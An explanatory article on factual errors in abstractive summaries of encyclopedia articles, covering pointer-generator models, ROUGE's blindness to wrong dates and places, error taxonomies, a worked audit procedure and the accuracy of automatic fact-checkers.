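# Factual errors in abstractive summaries of encyclopedia articles, and whether copy mechanisms reduce them

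## The task, the models and the kinds of error

In automatic text summarisation, a computer program produces a short version of a document. Encyclopedia articles suit this task well because most open with a lead, a section that summarises the rest. Leads also contain many facts a program can get wrong, such as birth years, provinces, populations and areas. An abstractive summariser, which generates its own wording, can produce a grammatical sentence that puts a town in the wrong province. A group of German Wikipedia summarisers from 2019 and 2020 misplaced people, plants and districts in this way, although most could copy words directly from the article.

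### Extracts and rewrites

Take an invented town, Harnau, with this article:

> Merchants from the coast founded Harnau in 1342. The town received market rights in 1407. It lies in the province of Westmark, near the border with Ostmark. Harnau has 8,460 inhabitants, of whom 1,210 live in the village of Lind. The town covers 37 square kilometres.

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied unchanged from the article, such as "Merchants from the coast founded Harnau in 1342. The town covers 37 square kilometres." An abstractive summary can use new wording, such as "Harnau is a market town in the province of Westmark, founded in 1342, with 8,460 inhabitants on 37 square kilometres."

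Abstractive summaries read better and fit in more information, but extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the article, are safer. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) explains that copying large chunks of text guarantees a basic level of grammar and accuracy, while only the abstractive approach can paraphrase and generalise. An extract cannot change a digit, but it can still mislead, for instance if it keeps "It lies in the province of Westmark" and drops the sentence that names the town.

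### How a model writes a summary

The usual abstractive model of the late 2010s was an encoder-decoder: one neural network, the encoder, reads the source, and a second, the decoder, writes the summary one word at a time. The baseline model of See and colleagues is a typical case. A program first cuts the article into tokens, which here are whole words. The encoder reads them in both directions and turns each token $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$ that represents the word in its context. At each step $t$ the decoder has a state $s_t$, which carries what it has written so far, and it uses that state to score every source token:

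$$e_i^t = v \cdot \tanh(A h_i + B s_t + c), \qquad a_i^t = \frac{\exp(e_i^t)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j^t)}$$

Training sets the values of $v$, $A$, $B$ and $c$. The softmax function, on the right, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights, called the attention, determine how much each source word counts for the next word of the summary. The model then takes the weighted average of the source representations, $h_t^* = \sum_i a_i^t h_i$, and uses it with $s_t$ to compute a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary of 50,000. If the decoder has just written "Harnau, founded in", most of the attention should fall on "1342" and the model should give "1342" the highest probability, but the equations don't guarantee either.

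The fixed vocabulary is a separate problem for encyclopedia text, because the model cannot write a word that is missing from it. Summarizing a news story about the Nigerian politician Muhammadu Buhari, the baseline put a placeholder for unknown words where his name belonged. It also wrote that he was confident he could "destabilize nigeria's economy", when the article said he had promised to fight corruption and violence. See and colleagues proposed the pointer-generator as a remedy, which lets the model copy a word from the source instead. Another remedy is to build the vocabulary from fragments of words. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018) used 32,000 such fragments, from which a model can spell out rare names and numbers. But a population figure may then take several steps to write, and each step can go wrong.

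A model of this kind learns from pairs of articles and human-written summaries; See and colleagues had 287,226 pairs from CNN and the Daily Mail. During training the decoder sees the true beginning of the reference summary and has to predict its next word $w_t^*$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average over all $T$ words of the summary:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t^*)$$

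The training loss for a word is 0.69 if the model gives the right word a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability is 0.05. At a given probability, the loss is the same whether the word is "1342" or "with". This is one reason why such training does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to its source, a limitation that *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out.

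When the trained model summarises a new article, it has no reference summary, so the decoder uses its own last word as input for the next. Ideally, a search would find the summary with the highest total probability, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty words, and course slides from the University of Toronto (2026) list exhaustive search as computationally intractable. Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps only the few most probable beginnings (four in See and colleagues' work), extends each by one word, keeps the most probable few of the results, and repeats until the summary is complete.

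Beam search can choose a wrong figure even when the model gives the right one a higher probability. Suppose the correct year is 1342, and after "founded in" the model gives "1342" a probability of 0.5 and "1407" a probability of 0.3. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after "1342" and 0.8 after "1407", the products are 0.20 and 0.24, so the sequence with the wrong year ranks first.

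From about 2018 on, most developers pretrained their networks on a large body of general text before training them on article-summary pairs. Maynez and colleagues compared two versions of one architecture on BBC news, one starting from random values and the other from BERT, a pretrained language model. The pretrained version's share of faithful summaries was six percentage points higher. Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, analysed the output of four systems by hand and found that the two pretrained systems made fewer grammatical errors but not necessarily fewer factual errors. If both results hold, pretraining improved grammar more reliably than factual accuracy, which makes the remaining errors harder to notice.

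Today's large language models still predict one token at a time. Most have no separate encoder, so the source and the summary form a single sequence that the model continues. Liu and colleagues used this design early, in 2018, when they joined input and output with a separator and trained a model on the combined text. The biggest change since then is the scale of pretraining, which has reduced the need for article-summary pairs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models summarise well without task-specific training. Their training data also usually includes a great deal about any real town, so a figure in a summary of the town's article may come from the article or from that data.

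### What ROUGE counts

For two decades researchers have scored summaries mainly with ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced in 2004. It compares a machine summary with a reference summary that a person wrote, and never looks at the source. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams (runs of $n$ words) that also occur in the machine summary:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

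ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that the machine summary and the reference summary both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Later work usually reports F1, which combines recall (the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the machine summary) with precision (the share of the machine summary's n-grams that appear in the reference). When the two summaries are the same length, F1 equals recall.

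The abstractive summary of Harnau above can serve as the reference. It has 20 words and therefore 19 pairs of adjacent words. A machine summary that is identical except for the founding year, which it gives as 1407, matches 19 of the 20 words and 17 of the 19 pairs. A second summary swaps the population and the area, giving Harnau 37 inhabitants and 8,460 square kilometres. A third is correct but worded differently: "The Westmark market town of Harnau dates from 1342 and has 8,460 residents in an area of 37 square kilometres."

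| Machine summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong founding year | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Population and area swapped | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The wrong year lowers the ROUGE-1 score by a twentieth, and the absurd swap doesn't lower it. In a longer summary, the wrong year would lower the score even less. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes this weakness more generally, saying that high overlap elsewhere in the text masks a small factual change. Lin gave an example in the original ROUGE paper. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, though their ROUGE-L scores differ, at 0.75 and 0.5.

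ROUGE scores for real summaries show the same pattern as those for the invented ones. In one of the BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used, the Conservative Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. Its summary still scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, compared with 66.7 for a nearly faultless summary of the same article. Across all the summaries that people checked, Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.197 with faithfulness, compared with 0.431 for an entailment model, which estimates whether the source implies the summary.

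Liu and colleagues defend the use of ROUGE for Wikipedia on the grounds that its articles have a fairly uniform style, so a good summary is more likely to resemble the reference. In their tests, higher scores went with human preference. But their raters were choosing the text they liked better, and a reader who does not know when Harnau was founded will like the version with 1407 just as much.

### Faithful or factual, intrinsic or extrinsic

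A summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true. Faithful summaries are usually factual, but a summary can be one without the other when the source is wrong or out of date. Suppose an article says that Harnau was founded in 1342, lies in Westmark and has 8,460 residents, but historians have since redated the founding to 1324, a reform has moved the town to Ostmark, and the population has grown to 9,100. A summary that repeats the article's details is faithful but false on all three counts, while one that gives the new details is factual but unfaithful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that has to answer from the document and replies "Paris" is correct, but it has hallucinated, meaning that it has produced content its source does not support.

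Research on news summaries often assumes that the source is correct. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicitly. The assumption is less reliable for an encyclopedia, where a population figure can go unrevised through several censuses.

Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations by where their material comes from. An intrinsic error misuses information in the source. For example, a summary might say that Harnau was founded in 1407 (the year of its market rights), place it in Ostmark (the neighbouring province) or give it 1,210 inhabitants (the figure for Lind). An extrinsic error adds something the source does not contain, such as a founding date of 1289, the province of Nordmark or a population of 12,000. In an ordinary-looking intrinsic error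 from *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020), the source puts a railway station 10 kilometres from an exhibition centre and 3 kilometres from a university, but the summary puts it 3 kilometres from the exhibition centre.

Other authors classify errors differently, which considerably changes the counts for figures. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source. Its example is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019. If 2021 appears nowhere in the source, the error is intrinsic under this definition but would be extrinsic if errors were sorted by origin. The same is true of almost any invented figure that replaces a stated one, so a study that sorts by contradiction will report many more intrinsic errors in dates and populations than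 a study that sorts by origin. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, count an addition as extrinsic only if it is also not factual. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results across such benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions.

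Sorting errors by origin is more useful for learning what copying can do. A model that copies every figure from the article about Harnau can never write 1289, because that figure is not in the article, but it can still easily write 1407.

### A true figure that the source lacks

The article about Goldsmith never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one pretrained model's output both correctly give it as 2016. Maynez and colleagues class this as a factual extrinsic hallucination. They report no consensus on whether a summariser may add information missing from the article, but they would allow it where the information is true and improves the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) lean the same way in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, where they found that much of the hallucinated content they examined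 was true and some of it was useful background. Bao and colleagues use a separate label, "benign", for additions that a reader would accept or welcome.

A strict rule can also put human writers at a disadvantage when their summaries are compared with models' summaries. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that human writers more often add outside facts on purpose, to give context, while models more often make them up. A check against the source alone counts both as hallucination. On one of their five datasets, popular summaries of scientific papers, the human summaries scored below the average of five current models under such a check. Their scores recovered when the checkers also consulted outside sources.

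For figures, though, the strict rule seems better. If Harnau's article did not mention its area and a model wrote "37 square kilometres" from memory, nobody with only the article could tell that figure from a guess. Guesses have been common. In the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, over 90 per cent of the extrinsic additions were false. Automatic judges do not solve this. Qi and colleagues built 1,336 test summaries, a third of them with a true but unsupported description (Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom") and a third with a false one (Belfast as "a city in America"), and asked language models to tell these apart from clean summaries. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, reached an F1 of 0.50 with retrieved evidence, against 0.32 for random answers, and the true additions were the hardest to classify. An editor who wants the area in the summary can add it to the article first, with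 a reference.

### Summarising an article and writing one

"Generating Wikipedia" can mean writing a lead from the body of an existing article, or writing a new article from the documents it would cite. Liu and colleagues did the second. For each of about 1.9 million training articles, they gathered the text of the cited sources and added Google results for the article's section titles, ten pages per search. They removed the Wikipedia article itself and any near-copies. This was far too much text for a neural model of 2018, so a simple word-frequency method first ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the title. The model then took the top of that ranking, up to 11,000 tokens, as input and generated the lead.

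The source documents matter a great deal for accuracy. Liu and colleagues also trained a model that received only a title, and asked it for an article on *Wings Over Kansas*, an aviation website from 1998. One attempt described a number-one album of that name, and another described a feature film from 2010. A model that had the reference documents wrote about the website.

Figures in a summary of several documents are harder to check than those in a summary of a single article. Only 59 per cent of the words in the Wikipedia leads occurred anywhere in their source documents, against 76 per cent for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so the reference text contains a good deal that the model could not have read. The documents may also give different figures for a population or a date, and a summary can then match one document and contradict another. The model's article on the website says it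 has visitors from over 225 countries, while the Wikipedia article says over 125. The model could have made a mistake, or the figure could come from one of the documents, and the only way to find out is to check them.

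## Finding and counting wrong dates, places and quantities

To find the errors in a summary, an auditor has to check every date, place and quantity in it, including those that look right. The procedure below is close to the one Thomson and Reiter describe in *Generation Challenges* (2021). They paid three people to mark the errors in 90 basketball reports that neural networks had written from game statistics. Each annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes for a text of about 300 words, and the whole process cost about $30 per text. A summary of an encyclopedia article is often two sentences long, but the auditor may have to search the whole article for each item.

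### An audit in four steps

1. Mark every date, place and quantity in the summary, right or wrong. This includes ordinals, numbers written as words, and adjectives made from place names, such as "Austrian". Thomson and Reiter also counted "a" where it means one, and found 34 errors of that sort in 60 reports.
2. Put the items into a standard format. German articles write 8.460 for 8,460, so a program that expects English conventions would read Harnau's population as about eight and a half.
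3. Find the passage in the source that supports the item. The same figure somewhere in the article is not enough, because it has to describe the same thing.
4. Label the item as supported, as an intrinsic error or as an extrinsic error, going by where the wrong material comes from.

Suppose a model writes: "Harnau, founded in 1407, is a town of about 8,500 people in Westmark. It covers 14 square miles, and one in seven residents lives in Lind. The town church dates from 1512."

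| Item | What the article has | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1407 | Founding in 1342, market rights in 1407 | Intrinsic error |
| About 8,500 | 8,460 | Supported (rounded) |
| Westmark | Westmark | Supported |
| 14 square miles | 37 square kilometres, or 14.3 square miles | Supported (converted) |
| One in seven | 1,210 of 8,460, or 14.3 per cent | Supported (calculated) |
| Lind | Lind | Supported |
| 1512 | No church | Extrinsic error |

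Two of the seven items are wrong, an error rate of 29 per cent. The auditor also has to record the five correct items, because the rate can't be calculated without them.

Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. If a model writes that Lind has 8,460 inhabitants and covers 37 square kilometres, either the place is wrong or both quantities are. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose the smallest number of corrections, and to prefer changing a name over changing a number. Under that rule, the sentence has one wrong place and no wrong quantities. The rule is not always easy to follow. In one sentence about a basketball player, two annotators marked seven errors and the third, who had settled on a different player, marked nine.

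The auditor also has to decide which text counts as the source. Venzin, Deriu and colleagues (2019), in *Fact-aware Abstractive Text Summarization using a Pointer-Generator Network*, cut every German Wikipedia article to its first 400 tokens, although the average article had 709. If a summary contains a fact from the part they cut, a reader can confirm it in the full article, but the model must have produced it by chance or from its training data. It makes sense to use the whole article to check whether the summary is accurate, and only the text the model received to check whether the model added facts.

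### Rounded, calculated, converted and outdated figures

A rounding rule has to accept "about 8,500" without letting real errors through. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, compares quantities in scientific sentences and treats two figures as equal if they agree within 1 per cent after conversion to the same unit. For Harnau's 8,460 inhabitants, that tolerance would accept 8,500 but reject 8,000, even though "about 8,000" is reasonable. It seems fairer to round the source's figure as coarsely as the summary does. 8,460 rounds to 8,500 in hundreds and 8,000 in thousands, so both pass and 9,000 fails. Years need an exact match, because 1 per cent of 1342 is 13 years and a percentage rule would accept 1350 as the founding date. Words like "over" and "nearly" are part of the item too, since "nearly 8,500" is right and "over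 8,500" is wrong.

Calculated figures, especially ages, need more care. *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text* (Goodrich, Rao and colleagues, 2019) uses the Wikipedia lead about the American actor Peter Duryea as an example. Duryea was born on July 14, 1939 and died on March 24, 2013. Subtracting the years gives 74, but he died before his birthday, at 73. If an article gives only the two years, either age is possible. A miscalculated figure fits neither error label well, because the figure is not in the source but the numbers used to calculate it are. Thomson and Reiter found that both wrongly copied and wrongly calculated numbers were common, so miscalculations are worth labeling separately.

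When a summary changes the units, the auditor converts the figure and then applies the rounding rule. Harnau's area of 37 square kilometres equals 3,700 hectares or 14.3 square miles. A summary that gives "37 square miles" would make the town 2.6 times as large, but a check that matches only the number 37 would miss the error.

An outdated figure counts as supported if it matches the article, because the audit tests whether the summary is faithful to its source. Auditors who also want to check whether the figure is factual can record that in a separate column. However, a strict auditor would mark an error if the summary drops the figure's date and so presents it as current, for example by stating that a town has 8,460 inhabitants when the article gives that number for 2011.

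### Austria, China and Kaliningrad

Frefel (2020), in *Summarization Corpora of Wikipedia Articles*, trained three summarisers on German Wikipedia articles and printed their summaries of three articles. All three models could copy words from the source. The first was a pointer-generator based on the work of See and colleagues. The second was a pointer-transformer, which used the newer Transformer network. The third was also a pointer-transformer, but it rewrote sentences that a separate step had first selected from the article.

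| Article | Pointer-generator | Pointer-transformer | Pointer-transformer with extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter Ehret, in the Baden-Württemberg parliament 2006–2011 | Austrian parliament, 2006–2011 | Right parliament and years | Right parliament and years |
| A willow native to Europe and western Siberia | China | North-eastern China | Northern, eastern and southern Europe |
| The district of St. Ingbert, 1902–1974, now mostly in the Saarpfalz district | "Prussian province of Kaliningrad" | Prussian Rhine Province | Federal Republic of Germany, 1902–1974 |

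The pointer-generator gets a place wrong in every summary. In the sentence about Ehret, it gives both years correctly but attaches them to another country's parliament. Such an error is easy to miss. In the discussion, Frefel notes false information in the summaries of the willow and the district, but not in the one that mentions Ehret.

The summary of the willow article also gives the leaf length as 6 to 10 centimetres. Frefel printed only parts of the articles, and those parts neither confirm nor contradict that length. For the same reason, "China" and "Austria" are only probably extrinsic errors. Neither word is in the printed text, but an omitted passage could mention a related willow from China.

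One summary of the St. Ingbert article mentions a Prussian province of Kaliningrad. Prussia never had a province by that name, which the Soviet Union gave to the formerly German city of Königsberg in 1946. The pointer-transformer's summary sounds much more plausible but is also wrong. It puts the district in Prussia and makes Zweibrücken one of its towns, but according to the article, the district was formed in 1902 from part of the Bavarian administrative area of Zweibrücken. This misuse of Zweibrücken is an intrinsic error. The summary also describes the district as of 1 January 1957, the day the Saarland joined West Germany, but that date doesn't appear in the printed text.

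The third model generated the claim that St. Ingbert was a district in the Federal Republic of Germany from 1902 to 1974. Both years are in the article, and the district was in the Federal Republic when it ceased to exist. But the Federal Republic was founded in 1949, so the claim is false for the first 47 years. An auditor who checks each item separately will miss this error, which is a reason to reread each sentence as a whole afterwards.

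Across these three articles, the pointer-generator misplaced three subjects, the pointer-transformer two, and the model with extraction none, apart from the anachronism. Their ROUGE-1 scores on the full test set improve in the same order, from 40.8 to 45.9 to 51.8. The error counts are weak evidence of how the models compare, because Frefel chose the examples to represent common categories of article, and three summaries per model are too few to establish an error rate.

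Venzin and colleagues also printed three summaries, with the source articles in an appendix. One places the state agency for civic education in Lower Saxony in Gelsenkirchen. According to the article, the agency is in the centre of Hannover and its director previously ran an educational institution in Gelsenkirchen, so this is a clear intrinsic error. Another summary correctly says that the American politician Samuel Sullivan Cox represented Ohio in Congress from 1857 to 1865, but it omits his later years representing New York. The third calls Karl Georg Heinrich von Hoym a Prussian general, but he was a minister who had once joined a cavalry regiment as an officer cadet. An audit limited to dates, places and quantities would miss this error, since "Prussian" is right.

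Fecht, Blank and Zorn (2019), in *Sequential Transfer Learning in NLP for German Text Summarization*, give one example, about the Slovak ice hockey player Miroslav Lazo. Their model wrote that he had been under contract since 2010 with a club in Yekaterinburg, Russia. According to the reference summary, he has been with the Malmö Redhawks in Sweden since 2011. The year, club and league all differ, but fourteen of the twenty words match, which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 0.70 if capitalization is ignored. Fecht and colleagues warn that this overlap makes such errors hard to detect. They show the output and the reference but not the article, so the source of the error is unclear. If the article mentions an earlier spell in Yekaterinburg from 2010, the model confused two stages of his career, which is an intrinsic error. Otherwise, the model took the club from somewhere other than the article.

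### Two attempts to score German summaries

Venzin and Fecht entered their systems in a 2019 competition at SwissText, a Swiss conference on text analysis. The organisers supplied 100,000 German Wikipedia articles with reference summaries and received five entries. They scored the entries with a version of ROUGE adapted to German, which reduces words to their stems and splits compounds, so that *Polizeiauto* (police car) can match *Auto*. They did not rank the entries because, as SwissText's *Introduction to the German Text Summarization Challenge* (2019) explains, ROUGE does not adequately capture frequent errors such as repeated words and false facts. A ranking by score would have shown little anyway, because four of the five entries had a ROUGE-1 between 39.8 and 40.9. Fecht's entry had the highest ROUGE-1.

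The aim of the following year's competition was to find a better measure of summary quality than ROUGE. Frefel, Vogel and Märki report in *2nd German Text Summarization Challenge* (2020) that participants received 24 articles, each with a reference summary and nine other summaries by algorithms and people. The organisers had scored the quality of each of these 216 other summaries from 0 to 1, and participants had to predict the scores.

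| Entry | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| David Biesner | 29.0 |
| UPB | 32.0 |
| ROUGE-1 (baseline) | 32.1 |
| Inovex | 34.6 |

The organisers must have multiplied these errors by some factor, since predictions between 0 and 1 can't be off by 29, but the errors can still be compared as ratios. The winner's error was about a tenth lower than that of plain ROUGE-1, the runner-up did practically no better than ROUGE-1, and the last entry did worse. Even the winning method, by Biesner, Brito and colleagues, relied partly on ROUGE. It also used other scores, including a measure based on word frequencies and a comparison of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, but none of these scores involves looking up dates.

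However, the competition organisers' quality scores covered grammar, brevity and original wording as well as correct content, so a system that detected wrong provinces perfectly might not have won.

### Comparing facts instead of words

Goodrich and colleagues took a more direct route. They reduce each text to facts with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harnau, founded in, 1342). A program extracts these from the reference $T$ and from the generated summary $G$, and keeps only facts whose subject and relation occur in both. Call the remaining sets $F'_T$ and $F'_G$. The score is the share of the summary's remaining facts that also have the right object:

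$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|F'_T \cap F'_G|}{|F'_G|}$$

If a reference gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1963 and a summary gives it as 1961, the score is 0, while ROUGE-1 is 0.83. The Duryea example comes from a real summariser, Liu and colleagues' 2018 Wikipedia model. It gave the actor's birth date as April 23, 1907. The year is when Duryea's father was born, and the day and month do not appear in the reference.

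The researchers made training examples for the extraction program from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Software found the names and dates in each Wikipedia article and checked whether Wikidata connected them with the article's subject. If Wikidata lists Honolulu as Barack Obama's place of birth, an article that mentions both becomes an example of that relation. This produced 2.5 million examples for the best-performing extractor, but the labels are rough because Wikidata is incomplete. Two people reviewed facts that counted as wrong under these labels and found that 78 per cent were right.

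The extractor did much better on dates than on places, with an F1 of 0.96 for dates of birth, 0.72 for places of birth and 0.75 for the region where something is located. Goodrich and colleagues report results for ten common relations, which do not include population or area, so the extractor remains untested on the figures that matter most in an article on a town.

In one experiment, the researchers swapped dates, places and people within Wikipedia leads, for example changing Obama's birthplace to Chicago and his birth date to his wedding date. ROUGE-1 still gave these texts 97 out of 100. The fact-based score reflected the errors much better, falling to 65, but this was still well above the 31 that the researchers expected from the number of facts they had corrupted.

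The best version of the measure agreed with human ratings only slightly more than ROUGE-2 did. Four people rated 30 generated leads about actors and 30 on random subjects. The measure's correlation with their ratings was 0.668 for the actors, compared with 0.639 for ROUGE-2, and 0.453 for the random subjects, compared with 0.435. With 30 summaries in each set, differences this small could easily be chance.

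Another problem for an audit is that the formula uses the real lead instead of the article. If Harnau's lead doesn't give a founding date, the formula excludes an invented one, so the error doesn't lower the score. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) describes a later measure that compares the summary with the source. The measure splits each sentence into who did what to whom, with separate slots for time and location, so "Merchants founded Harnau in 1342" and "Merchants founded Harnau in 1407" differ only in the time slot.

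Current versions of this method use a large language model to extract the facts. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), which tests AI systems that write whole encyclopedia articles, has one model list the facts in the Wikipedia article and in the generated one. For each Wikipedia fact, it then retrieves the ten most relevant generated statements and checks whether they agree with it. Missing and conflicting facts both get no credit, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as an omitted one. This is fine for measuring coverage, but counting errors requires separating the two. A second score measures how many of the generated article's statements are supported by the sources it cites.

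### How good the checkers are now

The best language models of 2026 are very good at checking numbers in single sentences. Zhang had a model rewrite 741 scientific sentences into 1,500 summaries. Some were faithful, and others had a wrong unit, a figure off by a factor of ten or more, an unsupported claim, or what Zhang calls a relation error, which includes a smaller change to a number and a value attached to the wrong thing. The checker had to label each summary as faithful or as having one of these four errors. Averaged over the five labels, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 of 0.973 and GPT-5.5 had 0.951. On relation errors, which would include the Gelsenkirchen example, they reached 0.959 and 0.940.

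These figures probably overstate the models' performance somewhat. Each source was one sentence with at most three quantities, so the models didn't have to search an article. Language models also wrote the answer key. Two labelled every summary, and Opus 4.7 itself decided the 140 cases where they disagreed. A person who labelled 50 of the summaries agreed with the key on 47, so the key is fairly accurate, but Opus 4.7's two-point lead over GPT-5.5 may partly reflect its role in writing the key.

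Smaller checkers had trouble with converted units. Zhang trained a compact model that reached 0.899 on the main test, then gave it correct summaries in which a quantity appeared in another unit, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K. It accepted only 36.5 per cent of them, while the much larger DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 83.4 per cent. Extra training on converted quantities raised the compact model's rate to 98.2 per cent. Without such training, a checker might well flag Harnau's 14 square miles as an error. Zhang also reports that older ready-made checkers scored zero on figures with the wrong order of magnitude, but this is an artefact of the scoring. Those checkers output only yes or no, and the rule that converted a "no" into one of the five labels could never produce the label for order-of-magnitude errors.

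Results on longer documents are lower. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted errors in summaries of news and encyclopedia texts and asked models to name the type of error. For errors of circumstance, such as a wrong time or place, GPT-5 named the type correctly in 62 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 45 per cent. The researchers' own two checkers scored 79 and 88 per cent. The sample is small (GPT-5's result corresponds to 18 of 29 cases), and a model that detects the error but names the wrong type gets no credit. GPT-5 also correctly judged only 41 per cent of the error-free summaries to have no error.

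Bai and colleagues trained their checkers on errors planted by the same procedure, which gave the checkers a considerable advantage. This advantage nearly disappeared on FRANK, an older collection of errors that summarisers had made themselves. When the task was only to judge summaries right or wrong, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong summaries) of 76.5 per cent on FRANK, and the specialised checkers had about 77.

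All of these tests give the checker the source, which matters a great deal. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted errors in articles from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* and asked models to find the wrong words using only general knowledge. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 52 per cent.

A checker that is right nine times out of ten can greatly overcount errors when they are rare. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several language models with an annotator who labelled 492 summary sentences as faithful or not. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, depending on the dataset, and a small Llama model on up to 29 per cent. If 30 of 1,000 items are wrong, and a checker misjudges a tenth of both the wrong and the correct ones, it flags 27 errors and 97 correct items. The apparent error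 rate is then 12.4 per cent instead of 3.

It is possible to correct for this. Let $s$ be the share of wrong items that the checker flags, $f$ the share of correct items that it flags, and $q$ the share of all items that it flags. The true error rate $p$ satisfies

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

With $q = 0.124$, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, this gives back 0.03. To estimate $s$ and $f$, a person has to check a random sample of the items the program flagged and another of those it passed. When errors are rare, the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the checker really flags 11 per cent of the correct items, not 10, the same 124 flags imply an error rate of 1.8 per cent.

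A practical compromise is to have software highlight suspicious passages for one human annotator, who then decides which contain errors. A group at Laval University got the best results this way in Thomson and Reiter's competition, which invited teams to find the errors in 30 of the basketball reports. This was much quicker than having three people read everything. The software is far better now, but an auditor who looks only at highlighted items will still miss any errors the software missed, which is the reason for also checking a sample of the items it passed.

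### Whether errors cluster on quantities

If an audit finds 30 errors among 200 quantities and 30 among 1,000 other items, the error rates are 15 per cent and 3 per cent. Quantities are then five times as likely to be wrong, even though the error counts are equal.

| | Items | Errors | Share of all errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 200 | 30 | 50% | 15% |
| Other items | 1,000 | 30 | 50% | 3% |

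To see whether such a gap could be chance, compare it with the gap that would arise if both groups had the same rate. The overall rate is 60 in 1,200, or 5 per cent, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)} \approx 0.017.$$

The difference of 0.12 is about seven standard errors, far more than chance would explain. Quantities are five times as likely to be wrong, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 8.

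This calculation wrongly treats the items as independent. A model that confuses two towns may get the population, the area and the founding year all wrong. The usual remedy is to resample whole summaries. The auditor draws as many summaries as the audit covered, at random and with repeats allowed, calculates the ratio of the two rates, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the ratios gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty better and is usually wider. It also helps to decide in advance what counts as an "other item" and how to treat sentences that could be corrected in more than one way, because a preference for correcting names will lower the count for quantities.

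Most published error counts leave out how many items could have been wrong. In 60 basketball reports, Thomson and Reiter found 474 wrong numbers, 334 wrong words and 317 wrong names. Numbers were the most common error, but basketball reports are full of numbers, and without totals for the correct numbers and names, their error rates can't be compared. Newspaper corrections have the same limitation. Iwamoto and colleagues classified 234 corrections in *Nikkei* and found that 79, about a third, concerned numbers, including 24 dates. *Nikkei* is a business paper, so that share could reflect how many numbers it prints.

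Their comparison with machine errors is more useful to an auditor. Fifteen of the journalists' errors changed the number of digits, such as writing two tons instead of 20,000. In the benchmark of machine errors they examined, most wrong numbers had as many digits as the correct ones. A check for absurd magnitudes would therefore catch journalists' errors more often than models' errors.

*FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports failure rates per mention for summarisers, having tested five on news. Each test cut off a human-written summary just before a name or number, then compared the probability the model gave to the right continuation with the probabilities it gave to other names and numbers from the article. The model failed if it gave a wrong one a higher probability at any point. The table shows how often three of the models failed on BBC articles and on articles from CNN and the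 *Daily Mail*.

| Model | BBC: numbers | BBC: names | CNN/*Daily Mail*: numbers | CNN/*Daily Mail*: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 43.4% | 33.2% | 31.9% | 40.2% |
| BART | 31.6% | 25.0% | 23.8% | 32.2% |
| PEGASUS | 29.0% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 29.6% |

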